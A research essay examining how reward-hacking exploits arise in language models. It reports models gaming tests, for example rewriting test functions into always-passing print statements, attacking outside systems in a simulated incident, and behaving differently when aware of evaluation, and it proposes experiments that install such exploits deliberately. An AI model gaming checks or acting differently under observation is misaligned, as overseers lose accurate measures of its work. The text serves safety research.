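Anthropic's figures show that the frequency of severe incidents can depend heavily on how often models have the opportunity to cause them. The first three incidents comprised six runs out of roughly 141,000 in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet, or about 1 in 23,500. After finding the fourth, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as severe. The four incidents therefore account for seven runs in 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million. But when Anthropic simulated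 the circumstances of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

The three figures cover different models, and the searches may have missed some cases, but most of the difference is probably due to how often the models had an opportunity to use each exploit. Those opportunities depend on the environment and don't affect an exploit's volume, which is a property of the weights. Weights that would lead a model to attack outside systems in 80% of suitable situations belong to the exploit's region even if no such situation ever arises. A frequency of 1 in 69 million is therefore almost no evidence of how narrow that region is.

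An exploit may also be rare because the model almost never tries it to begin with, which gives training little chance to reinforce it. A model that hadn't been through Denison and colleagues' curriculum never tampered in 100,000 trials, but after training on other exploits, tampering became frequent enough to reinforce. Other possible reasons are that the model tries the exploit but can't carry it out, or that developers have trained the model not to use it.

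Any of these explanations could make an exploit rare even if its region of parameter space isn't especially small. The region could still be narrow, but counting incidents can't show that. The counts are better evidence against narrowness, because an exploit that appears in many models trained on many different mixtures of tasks can't require one very particular path through parameter space.

### Shared methods, filtering and awareness of tests

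That argument is weakened by the fact that the companies' models aren't independent. Gui's nine models came from six companies, but all of them may have learned from similar environments. Developers usually build repository tasks by copying an entire public project and resetting it to an earlier state, and careless processing leaves the later history in the copy. Several companies could have made this mistake and taught their models the same habit.

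Models also learn from one another's outputs. In *Countdown-Code*, training on a small number of cheating solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini made some open models prone to cheating. Models are pretrained on much of the same public text, including discussions of exploits, and MacDiarmid and colleagues used documents of this kind to teach their models how to hack. If two companies' models use the same trick, they may have found it separately or learned it from the same source.

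The rates in released models also reflect what companies have removed. Anthropic discarded the version of Mythos Preview that had learned to write to an imaginary reviewer, so no user ever saw it. Claude Opus 4.8 did not cheat in Gui's test, possibly because its training seldom reached the exploit, or because Anthropic closed the loopholes or trained the habit away. Released models therefore probably cheat less than they would have without this filtering. But many of the tests use impossible tasks or deliberate temptations, so they produce more cheating than everyday use does.

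Results can be even harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts on a set of tasks with tempting shortcuts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But on one task, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line reduced the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2's low average could therefore partly reflect an ability to spot obvious traps, and the model did exploit a flaw in an ordinary benchmark task. The post describes these results as very tentative.

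Anthropic has seen a similar trend in its own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to affect a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic's published results don't make clear in which direction this changed the model's behaviour.

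### Does greater capability make extreme exploits ordinary?

A more capable model can carry out exploits that a weaker one could only attempt. Suppose that taking over a scoring process requires 20 steps. A model that succeeds at each step half the time completes all 20 about once in a million attempts, while one that succeeds 95% of the time completes them in 36% of attempts. Even if both models tried the exploit equally often, the stronger one would produce more than 300,000 times as many rewarded examples. Training could therefore easily reinforce an exploit in one generation of models that was almost never rewarded in the previous generation.

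Hu and colleagues provide some evidence that ability matters. They showed various models ten passing programs that a hacking model had written for other tasks, then asked each model to write its own program. The table gives the percentage of these new programs that were hacks.

| Model | Examples from the model that added a configuration file | Examples from the model that exited early |
|---|---|---|
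| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Most of the weaker models almost never adopted the exploits, while several of the stronger ones often did. But GPT-5.5, also a strong model, hardly ever hacked, so ability isn't enough. Hu and colleagues conclude that a model has to be both able and willing to use the exploits. However, their experiment tests copying, and finding an exploit without examples may take considerably more skill.

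Newer models often cheat less than their predecessors. Mythos Preview hacked less than Opus 4.6, and GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised target, which GPT-5.6 Sol often did not. In the simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, down from 80%. Anthropic suspects that changes to its training environments explain much of a related decline in biased reasoning. If so, companies have been reducing their models' willingness to cheat while the models' abilities have grown, and these comparisons can't separate the two effects. They are still evidence against the idea that extreme behaviour must become more common with each generation.

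Greater capability also makes honest solutions easier, so under a pass/fail reward, a stronger model trained on the same tasks might gain less reward from cheating. But companies tend to give stronger models harder tasks, which would restore some of the exploit's advantage.

If a task is broken and has no honest solution, greater ability can't raise the honest pass rate, but it can make cheating more likely to succeed. Anthropic has found that environments that are vulnerable to cheating, or impossible to solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. Greater capability is therefore most likely to make an extreme exploit common where it has no honest solution to compete with and only the model's skill has limited how often it succeeds.

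## Experiments that would separate the two views

Frontier models can't settle the dispute because their environments, starting habits and pre-release filtering all vary at once. Researchers could learn more by deliberately putting an exploit into a model and controlling how training rewards it. Five experiments of this kind would help show whether exploits are isolated or easy to reach. Earlier studies include parts of them, but apparently nobody has run any of the five in full.

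### Measuring an installed exploit

Researchers could install an extreme exploit by fine-tuning a model on demonstrations, rather than waiting for training to discover one. The demonstrations could show, for example, an agent finding its scoring program inside a sandbox and rewriting it in 20 steps. The researchers would fine-tune a second copy on honest solutions to the same tasks. Once both copies earned the same proxy reward and had moved the same distance from the original weights, they would add increasing amounts of noise to each and record how much it took to stop each one from working. They would also estimate each copy's LLC and volume.

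If extreme exploits are isolated, the exploiting copy should fail at lower noise levels and have a higher local learning coefficient (LLC) and a smaller volume. Otherwise, the two copies should differ no more than two honest solutions do. The honest tasks would need to take about as many steps as the exploit, because noise disrupts long sequences of actions more than short ones.

The main confound is how thoroughly each copy has learned its behaviour. Gröger and colleagues found that stronger behaviours occupied larger regions, with a rank correlation of 0.64 within each model. Matching the copies' rewards removes only some of this effect. A model that picks the right token 99.99% of the time gets hardly more reward than one that picks it 99% of the time, but it can probably tolerate more noise in its parameters. The experiment should therefore compare the copies at several stages of training.

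The experiment should test both random noise and small moves towards the honest solution, because an exploit could survive the first but fail after the second. Gröger and colleagues found a similar dependence on direction when they changed behaviours by adding a trained vector to a model's hidden states. Typically, half the gain remained when they rotated the vector by up to 50 degrees. For behaviours such as answering in a given language or persona, the limit fell to 26 degrees when they rotated the vector towards that of another such behaviour.

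The usual measures would also need adapting, ideally to count the noisy copies of a model that still exploit. Scherlis and Belrose mostly count a copy as equivalent only if its output probabilities barely change. If a model can fake test results in many ways, a copy might fail that criterion while still cheating every time. Reward alone would be too loose a criterion, since a copy that switched to honest work could keep its score.

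Estimating the LLC would be harder. Elliott and colleagues have done this for reinforcement learning only in a small grid world. Their formula reweights old trajectories, and if the probability of every token in a 500-token response changed by 1% in the same direction, the response's weight would change by a factor of about 145. The estimates would therefore be very noisy unless the researchers sampled new responses for each setting of the model's parameters, which would take a lot of compute.

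### Resuming training near the exploit

Researchers could test whether training leads back to the exploit after a perturbation, which noise tolerance alone doesn't show. They could perturb copies of the exploiting model until the copies used the exploit in only 10%, 1% or 0.1% of rollouts, then resume reinforcement learning from the original and from each copy, with perhaps ten seeds at each level. Most of the perturbed copies should return to the exploit if it has a large basin of attraction, but end up at honest solutions if it is isolated.

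Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed something similar without installing an exploit. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their programs. For about ten steps, the models often replaced the tests with new ones that their own programs failed. They then spent about 15 steps mostly trying to solve the problems honestly, with little success. Then they went back to replacing the tests, this time with print statements that always passed. Both models followed this pattern under all five seeds.

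The models returned to a different version of the exploit than the one they had stopped using. Researchers would therefore have to decide in advance whether to count a return to any exploit or only to the installed one.

A shortage of reward from honest solutions could also explain why a model returns to hacking. When the problems were easier, Phi kept solving them honestly and never went back to replacing the tests, but Llama solved fewer of them and did go back. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, and both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower.

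A comparison group would help separate the effect of the exploit's base rate from that of geometry. Researchers could fine-tune the original model on a few demonstrations until it used the exploit as often as a perturbed copy did, while occupying a different point in parameter space. If both groups went on to adopt the exploit equally often, the base rate would explain the result, and being near the installed solution would have no additional effect.

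Scherlis and Belrose suggest a more direct measurement: estimating the share of starting weights that lead to a given behaviour after training. They think this might be possible by calculating how the final weights change when the starting weights do. They haven't tried it, and in reinforcement learning the answer would also depend on the random seed.

### Varying reward and base rate separately

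Researchers could also plant a set of exploits, choose each one's reward and base rate independently, and train many seeds on each. If training amplifies whatever rewarded behaviour it samples, these two variables should predict most of the results. If extreme exploits are isolated, models should learn them less often than ordinary ones with the same reward and base rate. The set would therefore need both simple exploits and ones that take many steps.

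Prime Intellect's environment, which secretly rewards a word, comes close to allowing this. It gives the hidden word a weight of w and the visible task a weight of 1 − w, so researchers can change both the word and its reward. But raising w also lowers the reward for the visible task, so the task competes less with the hidden word.

The words differ in more than their base rates. Rewarding "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest raised the share of stories containing "iron" by 20 percentage points, apparently because the model started to write a different kind of story. Rewarding "copper", which fits a forest story easily, had almost no such side effects. "Tuesday" may therefore have spread slowly not only because it was rare but also because it required a larger change.

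Using the same exploit at every base rate would avoid this problem. One experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* kept the total initial probability of the accepted wrong answers fixed while varying their number. A similar method could set one exploit's base rate to 1 in 1,000 in some runs and 1 in 100,000 in others.

The experiment's main confound is that fine-tuning a model to use an exploit more often also moves its weights, perhaps towards the exploit's region. To check for this, researchers could leave the weights unchanged and insert the exploit into a fixed share of the rollouts.

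GRPO would be a poor choice for this experiment because it rescales rewards within each group, which would hide most of the effect of reward size. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used a version of GRPO without this rescaling.

The number of runs depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose one exploit takes hold in 5% of runs and another in 20%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The standard formula for the number of runs per arm is

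n ≈ [1.96·√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two frequencies and p is their average. With 0.05 and 0.20, n is about 75.

The 325 runs in *SimHack* took about 9,000 GPU hours, or roughly 28 hours each, on Nvidia A100 data-centre chips. Two arms of 75 runs each would therefore take about 4,200 GPU hours. The table shows how quickly the GPU time needed grows as the frequencies get smaller and closer together.

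| Frequencies to tell apart | Runs per arm | GPU hours for two arms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 10 | 560 |
| 5% and 20% | 75 | 4,200 |
| 1% and 5% | 285 | 16,000 |

The experiment would also take more compute with a larger model. *SimHack* reports an average of about 49 GPU hours for a run of Qwen3-4B, so the 150 runs would take about 7,350 GPU hours, compared with about 2,000 for Qwen3-0.6B. Prime Intellect reports spending $0.64 on a run of its 1B model, so 150 runs would cost less than $100.

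Testing every combination of two rewards and two base rates needn't double the compute, because each run contributes to both comparisons. But finding out whether reward matters more for rare exploits than for common ones would take about four times as many runs, or 16,800 GPU hours. Researchers could save some of those hours by recording when each exploit takes hold, not only whether it does.

### Planting a flat exploit

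Gradient regularisation and ES both reduced hacking in earlier experiments, but nobody checked whether the exploits they avoided were sharp. To test this, researchers could plant one flat exploit and one sharp one, with the same reward and base rate. They would need to add noise to the weights to confirm that one is flat and the other sharp.

Suppose an honest policy earns 0.7 on average and each exploit earns 1. With the noise that ES adds, the flat exploit still works 95% of the time and the sharp one only 50%, while the honest policy's reward hardly changes. ES maximises the average reward of noisy copies, so it should favour the flat exploit over the honest policy, and the honest policy over the sharp exploit. If flatness explains the earlier results, gradient regularisation should also favour the flat exploit over the sharp one. If both methods avoid both exploits, we can infer little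 from their earlier success about whether exploits are sharp.

The main confound is that a method can avoid an exploit by never finding it, as ES may have done in the experiment by Qiu and colleagues. To rule this out, some runs should start from models that already use each exploit. A method that rejects sharp solutions should then move away from the sharp exploit but keep the flat one.

Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on maths problems with separate rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. Without regularisation, the model focused too much on formatting. With gradient regularisation, it scored slightly lower on formatting but got more answers right. Many different answers can satisfy a formatting rule, so the solution that favours formatting may be flat, although they didn't measure its flatness. If it is flat, the benefit of gradient regularisation here didn't come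 from avoiding a sharp peak.

The implementation perturbs only the model's main layers, not the input or output layers. A flat exploit used in this test should therefore be flat in the main layers. An exploit that mostly changes the output layer might avoid the penalty no matter how sharp it is.

### Counting exploits around pretrained models

Researchers could measure the density of exploits by repeating Gan and Isola's count of task experts with the rate of hacking in place of the score. They could do this for models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, using tasks with a loophole and counting ordinary and extreme exploits separately. If extreme exploits are isolated, their density should stay near zero even as mathematics experts become common in larger models. Otherwise, it should rise with model size, as the density of experts does.

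This would take a lot of sampling. Researchers need about 300 rollouts from a copy that hacks 1% of the time to have a 95% chance of catching it. For 5,000 copies, that is 1.5 million rollouts per model, about as many as in 25 of the *SimHack* runs. Even if no copy hacked more often than the starting policy that Lyu and colleagues tested, about 160 would hack at least once by chance, so the researchers would have to retest every copy that hacked with new rollouts.

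The main confound is that noise may only change the model's choice of words. Dufour and colleagues matched most of the experts' gains by adding random biases to the output scores, and recovered much of the improvement by perturbing a single block of layers. A count of exploiting copies needs the same two comparisons. If random biases produced as many exploiting copies as noise did, the exploits would still be common nearby in parameter space, but they would probably be shallow habits such as printing a particular symbol.

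Larger models may also have learned from more varied data. Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue simple curves and found a dense neighbourhood of useful solutions only after pretraining on several kinds of curve, not on straight lines alone. A rise in exploits with model size could similarly come from pretraining text that describes more exploits.

Researchers could count exploits around successive checkpoints of one model. Gröger and colleagues did something similar with OLMo-2-7B, testing which tasks a small adjustment could improve. Small adjustments greatly improved text classification after only 9 billion tokens of pretraining, but did not usefully improve performance on expert questions until at least 105 billion.

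Finding no exploits in 5,000 copies would mean, with 95% confidence, that the density of exploits is below 0.06%. Gradient training could still reach them because it doesn't search at random.

### Results that would change minds

Someone who thinks extreme exploits are isolated should give the most weight to the results of resuming training. Suppose training resumed from copies of a model that used an extreme exploit in only 1 in 1,000 rollouts. If it returned to that exploit as reliably as to an ordinary exploit with the same reward, the extreme exploit's basin of attraction could not be especially small. The case for isolation would be weaker still if the extreme exploit also tolerated as much noise as an honest solution of the same length.

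If extreme exploits took hold in 5% of runs and ordinary ones in 20%, with the same reward and base rate, that would be evidence against the view that training reaches exploits easily. The evidence would be stronger if training moved away from an installed exploit that the model sampled at every step and that earned more than honest work.

None of this would directly refute Turner's prediction about ordinary training, because installing an exploit with demonstrations skips the step Turner thinks is unlikely. Turner would have more reason to reconsider if a model with no such preparation began to pursue reward directly during ordinary training. Yudkowsky's claim that lethal high-scoring options exist would be consistent with any of these results.

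Extreme exploits might also persist through training once installed, but never arise from training alone. Both sides could then accept the results and disagree only about base rates.

### Why honest runs can't rule out a rare exploit

Repeating a run with more seeds can't settle that disagreement. If none of 75 runs hack the reward, we can conclude with 95% confidence that hacking would occur in fewer than about 4% of such runs. But at *SimHack*'s average of about 59,000 rollouts per run, the 75 runs contain only about 4.5 million rollouts. An exploit with a base rate of one in a billion has a 0.4% chance of appearing even once.

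A 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once would require about 3 billion rollouts, which is about 50,000 runs or 1.4 million GPU hours. A single appearance might not be enough for training to amplify it.

Even this calculation assumes that the base rate stays the same. In a study of early warning signs, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on some kinds of coding exploit and tested it on others, with hints in the prompts. For four of the kinds tested, about 4,000 attempts at each of the first three checkpoints produced no exploits. By the end of training, the model used these exploits 44% of the time. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, but the result shows that learning some exploits can make others common.

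EleutherAI also tried to estimate low base rates without waiting for exploits to appear. The researchers started the model's reasoning with text likely to lead to an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 3 in a billion, while the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. The method missed most early exploits because they seldom followed reasoning about cheating. At one early checkpoint, 35 of the 56 exploits came after reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". A very low estimate from this method isn't a safe upper limit on the base rate.
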